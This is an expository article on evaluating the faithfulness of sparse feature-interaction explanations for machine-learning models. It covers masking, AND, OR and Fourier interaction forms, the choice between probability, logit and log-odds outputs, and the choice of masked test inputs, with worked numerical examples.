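# Measuring the faithfulness of sparse feature-interaction explanations

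## Masked inputs, interactions and the function they add up to

An interaction explanation accounts for a model's output on one input by listing a few parts of that input and a few combinations of parts, each with a number for how far it pushes the output up or down. If a language model classifies a film review as positive, the list might contain the word "impress" and the pair "never" and "fails". Researchers in explainable AI make such lists because the computation inside a large model is too big to follow step by step. A list is faithful to the extent that the sum of its numbers predicts the model's output when parts of the input are missing. Researchers can therefore measure faithfulness without asking people whether the list looks sensible.

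### Masking and the value function

A feature is a part of the input that an experimenter can remove on its own, such as a word, a sentence or a patch of an image. A language model cannot run on a sentence with a missing word, so experimenters remove a word by masking it, which means replacing it with a neutral stand-in. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, swap in a special mask token at the level of embeddings, the vectors into which a model first converts its words. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, use a baseline vector that is supposed to carry no information. With either method, masking "green" in "He is a green hand" means that the model runs on "He is a ___ hand".

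The value function f(S) is the single number a run yields when only the features in the set S remain and stand-ins replace the rest. For classifiers, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) mentions the logit of the predicted class, which is the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. For generated text, it uses the perplexity of the original answer, a measure of how unlikely that answer is under the model. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct next token, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. The example below also uses log-odds.

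With n features, each either kept or removed, there are 2^n masked inputs. Three words give 8 and six words give 64, while a review of 256 words gives more than 10^77. Once the sentence, the model and the stand-in are fixed, f is a table with one row per masked input, and an explanation is a statement about a function on sets. This applies to more than interaction explanations. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) traces 26 existing methods to an underlying set function of this sort. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) sorts such methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. Two methods that remove features differently, or record a different output, have different tables, so they explain different functions even if the model and the sentence are the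 same.

The following table is small enough to work through by hand. The words are "never" (N), "fails" (F) and "impress" (I), and a hypothetical classifier returns the log-odds that the review is positive.

| Words kept (S) | f(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| N | −1 |
| F | −2 |
| I | 2 |
| N, F | 1 |
| N, I | 1 |
| F, I | 0 |
| N, F, I | 3 |

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 3 to about 95%. "Never" and "fails" each lower the output when they appear alone but raise it when they appear together.

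From here on, S is the set of features kept. The literature has no agreed convention. Butler and colleagues use S for the words they keep. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, uses S for the masked words, but a few lines later describes a vector of zeros and ones in which zero marks a masked word, which is the opposite convention. Lou and colleagues also define S as the masked part, whereas *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with that paper, masks everything outside S. A reader who takes S in the table above to be the masked set will read −1 as the output without "never", when the correct value is 0.

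### Why one number per word is not enough

The best-known explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, give each feature a single score. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to illustrate the problem with this. Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but the scores don't show that the two words are positive only as a pair. Masking "never" alone flips the classifier's prediction to negative.

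In the three-word table, adding each word on its own to the fully masked input changes the output by −1, −2 and 2, which sum to −1, although the full output is 3. Removing each word on its own from the full input lowers the output by 3, 2 and 2, which sum to 7. Shapley values, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. They are 1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for "impress", which sum to 3. But used as predictions, they are off by 2 on four of the eight masked inputs, the ones that keep exactly one of "never" and "fails". The value for "fails" is also 0 even though masking it changes the output by 2 in every context, sometimes up and sometimes down.

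No other choice of scores would fix this. If each word had a fixed effect, f(N) + f(F) would equal f(none) + f(NF), but here the sums are −3 and 1.

*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, from the documentation of the software package shapiq, illustrates the same point with house prices. A model values a Californian house near San Francisco at $454,000, and Shapley values credit both its longitude and its latitude. When the interaction is scored separately, latitude has almost no effect by itself, because its Shapley value had combined its individual effect with the interaction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking. The verdict is supported by the match between the name "Rodney" in the claim and the name in the evidence, and highlighting "Rodney" as an important token does not capture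 that match.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus a baseline, and linear if a feature that interacts with nothing gets the score it would get on its own. For sufficiently rich classes of models, such scores do not guarantee that a user does better than random guessing at tasks like spotting a spurious feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can avoid this failure.

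### AND terms and OR terms

An AND interaction is an effect that enters the sum only when every feature in its set is present. Write a(T) for the effect attached to the set T. The output on any masked input is then the sum of the effects whose sets are fully present:

f(S) = Σ a(T), over all T ⊆ S.

To get the effects from the table, begin with the smallest sets and subtract what is already explained. Since f(none) is 0, the empty set gets 0, and the single words get −1, −2 and 2. For the pair "never" and "fails",

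a(NF) = f(NF) − f(N) − f(F) + f(none) = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4.

The pairs with "impress" come out at 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, and the triple at 3 − 1 − 1 − 0 − 1 − 2 + 2 − 0 = 0. Four effects are left, then: −1 for "never", −2 for "fails", 2 for "impress" and 4 for "never fails". The general rule is inclusion and exclusion, where |T| is the number of features in T, also known as the order of the interaction:

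a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) f(L), over all L ⊆ T.

a(T) is called the Möbius coefficient in mathematics and the Harsanyi dividend in game theory. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) checks the formula on a function in which one feature has an effect, a second has none and the pair adds a bonus. The formula returns exactly those three amounts. The version printed in Li and Zhang (2023), *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, has the whole set inside the sum where the subset belongs, which would make every interaction zero if taken literally.

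Shapley values can be computed directly from these effects, because each AND effect is split equally among its members. "Never" gets −1 plus half of 4, for a total of 1, and "fails" gets −2 plus the other half, for a total of 0.

An OR interaction is an effect that enters the sum when at least one feature in its set is present. Li and Zhang's example is a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative and the second adds little. With o(T) for the OR effect,

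f(S) = f(none) + Σ o(T), over all T that share a feature with S,

o(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) f(all features except L), over all L ⊆ T, for non-empty T.

As Chen and colleagues point out, an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of masked and unmasked exchanged. The AND calculation starts from the empty input and adds words, while the OR calculation starts from the full input and removes them. In the example, the OR effects are 3 for "never", 2 for "fails", 2 for "impress" and −4 for the pair. The single-word effects equal the losses from removing one word at a time.

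Two lists therefore reproduce all eight outputs exactly, even though "never" counts −1 in one and 3 in the other. Li and Zhang divide f into a part for AND effects and a part for OR effects, and look for the division that minimizes the sum of the effects' absolute sizes. That sum is 9 for the AND list above, but two mixed lists reproduce the table with a sum of 7. One has −1 for "fails", 2 for "impress", and an AND effect of 3 and an OR effect of −1 for the pair "never" and "fails", so "never" has no effect of its own. The other has 1 for "never", 2 for "impress", and an AND effect of 2 and an OR effect of −2 for the same pair, so "fails" has no effect of its own. The list is unique if it contains only AND effects, but it may not be if OR effects are also allowed. Chen and colleagues raise this ambiguity as a problem for the whole approach.

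### The Fourier form

A third way to write the same function uses terms that never switch off and only change sign. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the weight of a term that counts positively when an even number of the features in T is present and negatively when the number is odd:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), over all sets T,

F(T) = (1 / 2^n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), over all sets S.

For the pair "never" and "fails", the four inputs that keep both words or neither have outputs 0, 2, 1 and 3, which sum to 6. The four that keep exactly one have outputs −1, −2, 1 and 0, which sum to −2. The difference is 8, and dividing it by the number of inputs, also 8, gives a coefficient of 1. The other coefficients are calculated the same way.

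| Set | AND effect | OR effect | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| N | −1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| F | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| I | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| N, F | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| all others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column alone describes the same function. For the input that keeps "never" and "fails", the AND column gives −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. In the Fourier column, the sign of "never" flips because the word is present, and the sign of "impress" stays the same because the word is absent. The pair keeps its sign because both of its words are present and two is even. The Fourier terms therefore sum to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 1.

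The Fourier coefficient for the empty set is the average output over all eight inputs. "Impress" raises the output but has a negative coefficient, because the coefficient is multiplied by −1 when the word is present. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) codes a retained feature as 1 and a removed one as −1. With that coding, "never" and "impress" would have coefficients of 0.5 and 1, and the pair's coefficient would still be 1. The zero for "fails" means that its effect averages to zero over all contexts.

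To find the AND effect of T, Butler and colleagues add up the Fourier coefficients of T and of every set containing it, then multiply the sum by (−2)^|T|. For "never" that is −2 × (−0.5 + 1) = −1. The multiplier grows quickly with the order, which is a practical reason to compute in Fourier terms. A Fourier coefficient is an average over the outputs, so small errors in f stay small, but an AND effect of order five is a signed sum of 32 outputs, and their errors can accumulate. Kang and colleagues choose the Fourier form for this reason and derive AND effects from it.

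### The surrogate, and why it has to be short

Choose some of the terms, add them up, and the result is a simple function that predicts f(S) for any S. This function is the surrogate. In Fourier terms, with K for the collection of sets chosen,

f̂(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), over the sets T in K,

and a surrogate made of AND and OR effects adds the chosen effects that S triggers.

If K contains all 2^n sets, the surrogate matches the model's output exactly on every masked input. Qin and colleagues call this the universal matching property and cite it in support of treating interactions as the patterns that make up a model's internal logic. The theorem doesn't establish that by itself. It holds for any table of 2^n numbers, even random ones, because there are as many coefficients to adjust as outputs to match. A close match from a few terms would be informative, because random numbers would not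 produce one.

Trained models often do seem to allow a sparse explanation, meaning one that uses few of the 2^n possible terms. Lou and colleagues report that a prompt typically yields 50 to 150 interactions. Butler and colleagues fit a set of decision trees to a model's outputs and find that about 200 Fourier coefficients predict those outputs as well as the full set of trees does, both for film reviews of several hundred words and for captioned images. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), Butler, Kang and colleagues also observe that the terms that matter usually involve only a handful of features. Single-feature scores, such as Shapley values and the closely related Banzhaf values, are short lists too, but Kang (2024) found in *Learning to Understand* that sparse Möbius representations with the same number of terms were up to twice as faithful.

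Sparsity depends on the form, however. One AND effect among five words spreads over 32 Fourier coefficients, each 1/32 of its size, so a function with few terms in one form can have many in another. Dropping a term also changes the function differently in each form. Without the AND effect of "never", the surrogate is off by 1 on the four inputs that contain the word and exact on the other four, whereas dropping the Fourier term for "never" produces an error of 0.5 on all eight.

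### Faithful to the model, plausible to the reader

A list with "never fails" near the top looks convincing to anyone who knows English, whether or not it reflects how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation of how the model reached it.

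A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal correct answers, even though every highlight would be a false account of the model. They conclude that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Sun treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness to the person as separate qualities that each need their own test.

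An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. One interaction that Lou and colleagues extract, between "virtually" and "virginia", adds 0.19 to the score for the next token "min", which few readers would have guessed. If the model's outputs on masked inputs do contain that effect, a faithful explanation has to include it, and an editor who deleted it for looking odd would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

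The test is unusually direct for interaction explanations, because the surrogate is itself a function that one can run. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the general idea as fidelity, the degree to which an explanation can mimic the model's decisions. Here it means comparing f̂(S) with f(S) over a stated set of masked inputs, usually with the statistic R². The result is a matter of degree, as they recommend, since any explanation shorter than the model will be wrong somewhere. The test also rests on the assumption that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, which they identify in much of the literature but do not endorse. Two models with identical outputs on those inputs would get identical scores for the same surrogate, even if they computed the outputs differently.

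## Choosing the model output to reproduce: probability, logit or log-odds

A language model scores every token in the vocabulary, so an experimenter has to choose how to get a single number f(S) from those scores. Probability, log-probability and log-odds always agree on which of two masked inputs makes an answer more likely, but they give different sizes for the gap, and an interaction is a difference between such gaps. The choice therefore affects which interactions exist, how many terms a surrogate needs and what R² it gets (1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the average). Yet *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether attribution methods, which score the parts of an input, explain logits or probabilities.

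### Outputs for a single answer

A classifier computes a logit z for every class, and a language model computes one for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)), over all answers j.

An experimenter can read f(S) off at several points in this calculation.

| Output for answer c | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
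| Probability | p(c) | 0 to 1 |
| Logit | z(c) | unlimited |
| Log-probability | log p(c) = z(c) − log Σ exp(z(j)), over all j | 0 or below |
| Log-odds | log(p(c) / (1 − p(c))) = z(c) − log Σ exp(z(j)), over all j except c | unlimited |
| Difference from answer d | log p(c) − log p(d) = z(c) − z(d) | unlimited |

Probability is the easiest of these to explain to a person. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) gives the example of a coefficient of 1.61 in log-odds, which multiplies a person's odds by five. This raises a risk of 10% to 36%, 50% to 83%, and 90% to 98%. Users who are given only the coefficient have to do this conversion themselves, whereas an effect of 0.1 on probability means ten percentage points for everyone. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also recommends probability for communicating scientific findings, and shows that the most important features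 of a single model rank differently in probability and log-odds.

A surrogate adds up effects, and the sum can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing a model's answer to passages in its prompt, fits log-odds for this reason and calls them logit-scaled probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) follows the same design. *TRAK* (2023), which traces predictions to training examples, uses log-odds because linear functions approximate them well in theory and in practice. All three concern sums of single-feature effects, so they support log-odds as a target for additive surrogates. They don't establish that reproducing log-odds also takes the fewest interactions, though that is a natural guess.

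The raw logit has no upper or lower limit either, and Kang et al. and Butler et al. use the logit of the positive class for film reviews. But softmax depends only on differences between logits. If masking a word lowers the positive and negative logits by 2 each, the prediction stays the same, while f(S) drops by 2. An explanation can therefore reproduce the raw logit perfectly and still include effects that don't change the prediction. Measuring how often this happens requires more than the positive logit.

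Log-probability avoids this problem because it subtracts a term computed from all the answers together. However, it changes a lot when an unlikely answer becomes even less likely, and hardly at all when a likely answer becomes nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in the language model Llama-2, gives this as its reason for preferring log-odds. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, but it takes a large change in the model's final logits and so in the activations that produce them. The same step raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 13.8.

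With two classes, log-odds are also symmetric. The log-odds of "negative" are the log-odds of "positive" with the sign reversed, so flipping the signs of a surrogate for one class gives a surrogate for the other with the same R². With log-probability, the two classes give different interactions and, in general, different scores.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which developed the AND-OR method, generally uses log-odds. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) use the log-odds of the true class and credit this choice to work from 2021. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) allows either the logit or the log-odds of the target class. The choice of class also matters. When a model with many classes is wrong, the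 predicted class and the true class have different tables, so explaining why the model didn't choose the right answer doesn't explain why it gave that particular wrong one.

The difference between two logits, in the last row of the table, suits a question with named alternatives. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels, so an experimenter can compute it for a closed model that returns only log-probabilities. Kang and colleagues use it for "True" against "False" in a trolley problem, although their main text calls it the logit of "true". The difference does not account for any other answer. If "True" has probability 0.04 and "False" 0.01, the difference is 1.4 in favour of "True", but the log-odds of "True" are −3.2, because all the other answers together have probability 0.96.

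### Outputs for a generated answer

For an answer of m tokens, p(i) is the probability of the i-th token, given the masked prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

| Output for an answer of m tokens | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative log-perplexity | (1/m) Σ log p(i) |
| Sum of per-token log-odds | Σ log(p(i) / (1 − p(i))) |
| Log-odds of the whole answer | log(P / (1 − P)), where P = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(m) |

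In all three cases, the experimenter keeps the model's answer to the full input and computes how likely that answer is under each masked input. Kang and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to let the model write a new answer each time and measure how similar it is to the original, for instance by comparing embeddings. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats rescoring the original answer and generating a new one as methods for different questions.

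Kang and colleagues use negative log-perplexity for two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, while Butler and colleagues write "perplexity" for the same datasets. Because the answer is fixed, the minus sign and the division by m only multiply f by a constant, so they don't affect R². The logarithm does affect it, since average log-probabilities of −0.1, −1 and −5 correspond to perplexities of 1.1, 2.7 and 148. If Butler and colleagues mean "perplexity" literally, the masked inputs that make the answer very unlikely would dominate their scores. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they use the contrastive loss, which depends on how well the model tells the right pairings from the wrong ones.

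*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) sums the log-odds of the tokens. Compared with log-perplexity, this gives more weight to tokens the model is nearly certain of. Suppose the answer is "San Francisco" and masking a word in the prompt lowers the probability of "San" from 0.9 to 0.3. "Francisco" is nearly certain once "San" is there, and its probability falls from 0.99999 to 0.999. In log-probability, "San" accounts for more than 99% of the total change. In log-odds, "San" falls by 3.0 and "Francisco" by 4.6, so most of the explanation would concern a token that remained nearly certain after the masking.

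*ContextCite* uses the log-odds of the whole answer, which fall by 3.0 in this example, almost entirely because of "San". For long answers, the log-odds are nearly the same as the log-probability, because the answer's total probability P is usually tiny and 1 − P is then almost 1. At P = 0.01, the two differ by 0.01.

All these formulas also keep the earlier answer tokens fixed. Nguyen asked a language model 120 trivia questions and explained each answer token with Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients to attribute an output to parts of the input. When the answer's earlier tokens could receive credit, they got 29% of it and the question got 25%. A surrogate whose features all come from the prompt cannot capture the earlier tokens' contribution. It explains how the prompt affects each token given the answer so far, which is narrower than explaining how the prompt produced the whole answer.

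### An interaction on one scale can be absent on another

In this example, two features each add 3 to a starting log-odds of 0, and together they add 6. The last column gives the AND effect of the pair.

| Output | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.998 | −0.41 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.049 | −0.002 | −0.60 |

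The interaction in probability is therefore 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.5 = −0.41. Without an interaction term, a surrogate for probability would predict 1.41 for the input with both features. The negative term brings the prediction back below 1, and a reader could easily take it as evidence that the two features are redundant. They are redundant in the sense that either one is enough to make the model confident, but the model's logits may contain no interaction between them.

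Two features can also interact in log-odds and log-probability but not in probability, and the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose the probability is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.7 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The interaction is then zero in probability, 0.50 in log-odds and −0.09 in log-probability.

Statisticians who study binary outcomes such as illness have long known that interactions depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a disease strikes 1% of people, each of two exposures doubles the risk, and people with both have a risk of 4%. The risks multiply exactly, so the logarithm of the risk shows no interaction. The difference scale shows an excess of one percentage point (4 − 2 − 2 + 1), and the log-odds show an interaction of 0.01. All three results are correct on their own scales. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore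 defines the absence of an interaction separately for differences in probability, for log-risk and for log-odds. Similarly, a statement that two words interact is incomplete unless it specifies the model output.

Some interactions keep their sign under every such change of scale. In the running example, "never" lowers the output on its own but raises it when "fails" is present. Any scale that keeps the outputs in the same order preserves this reversal, so the AND effect of "never fails" stays positive and only its size changes. When one feature merely strengthens or weakens the effect of another, the sign of the interaction can change with the scale.

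Converting the eight log-odds of the running example into probabilities and log-probabilities, and computing the AND effects again, gives this:

| Set | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| N | −1 | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| F | −2 | −0.38 | −1.43 |
| I | 2 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| N, F | 4 | 0.84 | 2.43 |
| N, I | 0 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| F, I | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| N, F, I | 0 | −0.24 | −1.60 |

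Four effects reproduce the log-odds exactly. In probability, two more appear: 0.08 for "never" with "impress", and −0.24 for all three words. The effect for "fails" with "impress" is zero only because their separate log-odds, −2 and 2, happen to be equally far from 0. In log-probability, every set of words has a nonzero effect, and the effect of all three words is the second largest, not counting the constant.

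If an experimenter keeps only the original four sets, adds a constant and refits all five numbers to the probabilities, R² is 0.97, compared with 1 in log-odds. The classifier and the sentence are the same in both cases. Adding the four effects in log-odds and then converting the total to a probability, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f̂)), gets all eight probabilities right. However, each effect then no longer changes the probability by a fixed amount.

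The example is sparse in log-odds because that made it easier to construct, and a real model could be sparser on some other scale. The choice of scale does affect explanations of real models. When Nguyen attributed the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token to the words of the prompt, the three rankings of the words agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62 (1 would mean the same order).

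### Whether probability theory favours one scale

One could try to choose the output by asking what "no interaction" should mean for a classifier. Suppose two words each appear in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, half of all reviews are positive, and within each class the presence of one word is unrelated to the presence of the other. The words are then separate pieces of evidence. The probability that a review is positive is 0.5 if we don't know whether either word is present, 0.8 if we know only that one is, and 0.94 if we know that both are. In log-odds, each word adds 1.39 whether or not the other is known, so the interaction is 0, but it is −0.16 in probability and −0.31 in log-probability. By Bayes' rule, independent evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as *Forbidden Facts* also points out.

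Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, also start from independence within each class, and they favour log-probability. They distinguish classification from regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a price and differences between outputs are directly meaningful. Two features in a regression model therefore don't interact if the output is a sum of one part for each. For a classifier, they argue, independent contributions multiply, and a value function built on raw probabilities mixes them. This agrees with the two-word example, but they also claim that only differences in log-probability, and not in log-odds, give an interaction of zero for a classifier without interactions.

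Their result depends on how they remove features. *PredDiff* replaces a missing feature with many plausible values, averages the predicted probabilities and then takes the logarithm. This leaves a term that depends on how often the two features occur together. In the two-word example, that term accounts for the whole −0.31, because 34% of reviews contain both words, against 25% if the words were unrelated. Blücher and colleagues remove the term by drawing replacements for the two features independently, which they acknowledge gives the classifier somewhat unrealistic inputs. They also require a well-calibrated classifier, one whose probabilities match how often it is right.

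When removing a word means predicting from the other word alone, as in the example above, log-odds pass the test and log-probability fails it. Interaction explanations usually replace the word with a fixed stand-in instead, and the model's output is then not guaranteed to be the correct probability given the remaining words. The argument from independent evidence is therefore only a fairly weak reason to prefer log-odds for two classes. With three or more classes, it favours the difference between two log-probabilities, because log-odds combine all the other classes, and words that are independent within each class may not be independent within that mixture.

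### Saturation, and the case against log-odds

Probability saturates near 0 and 1, where changes in the logits barely move it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text, and whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. In one of the paper's examples, two cues both support a prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a considerable loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. An explanation of the probability would therefore make both cues look unimportant.

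That is a good argument for log-odds, and Delaunay tested it by running KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values, on both probabilities and log-odds. On natural text, using log-odds did not consistently help. On artificial decision rules, where he knew the right answer, KernelSHAP recovered OR interactions more reliably with log-odds when probabilities were saturated, but it did worse on AND interactions.

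An example with invented numbers reproduces the loss on AND rules. Suppose a model follows a clear AND rule, giving a probability of 0.001 with neither feature, 0.01 with either one alone and 0.99 with both. In probability, the interaction is 0.97 and each single feature has an effect of 0.009. In log-odds, the interaction is 6.9 and each single feature has an effect of 2.3. The step from 0.001 to 0.01, which users are unlikely to care about, is therefore a third as large as the interaction in log-odds. This is only a possible explanation for Delaunay's result, but it shows how log-odds can obscure an AND rule that is clear in probability.

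A more general objection to log-odds is that they give most weight to differences that change no decision. Going from p = 0.999 to p = 0.99999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, the same as going from 0.09 to 0.91. An example is a model whose probabilities on four masked inputs are 0.3, 0.7, 0.999 and 0.99999, with two surrogates that each make one kind of mistake.

| Surrogate | R² in log-odds | R² in probability |
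|---|---|---|
| Swaps 0.3 and 0.7, exact on the rest | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Swaps 0.999 and 0.99999, exact on the rest | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Measured in log-odds, the surrogate in the top row looks excellent even though it gets the model's decision wrong on half the inputs, while the one in the bottom row looks mediocre even though it gets every decision right. Scoring in log-odds therefore ranks the wrong surrogate higher if the aim is to predict what the model will decide. If the aim is to account for the evidence inside the model, the difference between 0.999 and 0.99999 is real because, by the argument in *Forbidden Facts*, the model needed very different logits to produce it. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes the same trade-off for logistic regression, where log-odds are a simple sum over the inputs but equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability.

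Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which rounding can produce, so experimenters who see only probabilities have to clip them. Delaunay keeps probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which limits log-odds to ±9.2. Clipping can create spurious interactions. If two features each add 6 to log-odds of 0, the correct total is 12, but the clipped total is 9.2, which gives an interaction of −2.8. Rounding causes similar errors below the limit, because log-odds rise by 0.70 when a probability goes from 0.98 to 0.99, but by only 0.04 when it goes from 0.50 to 0.51.

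A linear surrogate can fit probability less well when predictions are confident. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a probability and the factors behind it, each with a weight. They then altered the weights slightly, asked for the probability again and fitted a linear surrogate to the answers. For all four models and all three datasets, R² was higher when the reported probability was between 0.2 and 0.8 than when it was nearer 0 or 1. The gap was large for Gemini 2.5 Flash on film reviews (0.58 against 0.26) and small for Mistral Large on hateful text (0.22 against 0.20).

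*LAMP* attributes the low R² on confident predictions to the shape of the model's output, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, leaving less variation there for a surrogate to explain. Flatness alone would not lower R², because shrinking the output by a constant factor leaves R² unchanged. R² would fall if random variation in the model's answers did not shrink along with the signal, which is plausible for probabilities that a model states in words. In support of the paper's explanation, a statistical test found no evidence against a linear relationship for 466 of 529 surrogates, so a low R² on a confident prediction need not mean that the surrogate has the wrong form. Applying this finding to interaction explanations requires some caution, because the features in *LAMP* are weights that the model itself reports and the changes to them are small, whereas masking half the words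 in a review usually moves the output much further.

### A rule for choosing

The output should be the quantity that the explanation's user wants to predict or understand. If the user asks why a model preferred one specific answer to another, the output should be the difference between their log-probabilities, which equals the log-odds when there are only two classes. If the user asks how a person's estimated risk changes, it should be the probability. For a generated answer, negative log-perplexity is the safer default, because summed log-odds can give most of the weight to tokens that were never in doubt. The raw logit of one class is hard to justify when the other logits are available.

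Log-odds remain a reasonable default for two-class models if the experimenter checks how many masked inputs have probabilities near 0 or 1. If many do, it is worth also converting the surrogate's predictions back to probabilities and reporting the error on those. Predicting both outputs well is a harder test than predicting only one well. The experimenter should choose the output before seeing any scores, because trying four outputs and reporting the best R² would make almost any method look better than it is. The report should also state the target answer, any clipping and, for text, whether the original answer stayed fixed.

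Nguyen also requires a faithfulness test to use the same output as the explanation. Someone who computes interactions in log-odds and checks them against changes in probability, without converting the predictions, will find errors caused by the mismatch.

For the same reason, R² values for different outputs are not comparable, even though R² has no units. Each value measures error relative to the variation in its own f, so 0.94 for one paper's log-odds cannot be ranked against 0.90 for another's class logit. In the table of two surrogates above, one surrogate has an R² of 0.94 or 0.03 depending on the output. Comparing two methods requires fitting and testing both on the same f. If one paper used log-odds and another used probability, a reader with the individual predictions can convert one into the other, but the logit of a single class cannot be converted to a probability without the other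 classes' logits.

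## Choosing the masked inputs on which to test

A faithfulness score averages a surrogate's errors over a set of masked inputs. It depends on what replaces a masked word, how many words the masked inputs keep, and whether the surrogate was fitted to those same inputs. Each can change R² a great deal even when the model and the output stay the same.

### What stands in for a missing word

Kang and colleagues replace a masked word with the token that stands for words outside a model's vocabulary. They divide an image into a 6 × 8 grid and blur the masked cells. Butler and colleagues use the same token for film reviews and mention replacing a masked image patch with a vector of zeros.

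*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls this kind of fixed stand-in a baseline and describes two alternatives that average the model's output over many replacements. The marginal approach draws replacements from the data, ignoring the words that remain, so "never" might become "table". The conditional approach draws only replacements that fit the remaining words, so "never fails to impress" might become "rarely fails to impress" or "often fails to impress". Enouen and Liu prefer the conditional approach because the baseline and marginal approaches give too much weight to the algebra of the model and too little to the statistics of the data.

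The conditional approach replaces masked words with words that are likely given the ones kept. Preferring it is debatable when testing an interaction explanation, because the surrogate is supposed to reproduce the function the model computes. Under the conditional approach, even a word that the model ignores can have an effect, since keeping it changes which replacements are likely for its neighbours. Using a fixed stand-in for masked words also takes only one model run per masked input.

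A fixed stand-in for a masked word may not be neutral. Suppose the stand-in for "never" keeps a quarter of the word's influence, perhaps because the model partly predicts the missing word from "fails to impress". In the three-word example, the AND effects were −1 for "never", −2 for "fails", 2 for "impress" and 4 for "never fails". With this stand-in they become −0.75, −1, 2 and 3, plus a constant of −0.25. The effect of "fails" halves even though only the stand-in for "never" has changed. Each set of effects reproduces its own eight outputs exactly, so R² is 1 for both and can't be used to tell which stand-in is better.

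### The objection that masked inputs are unnatural

Models learn from whole sentences and images, so a review with half its words replaced looks different from their training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan flips the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

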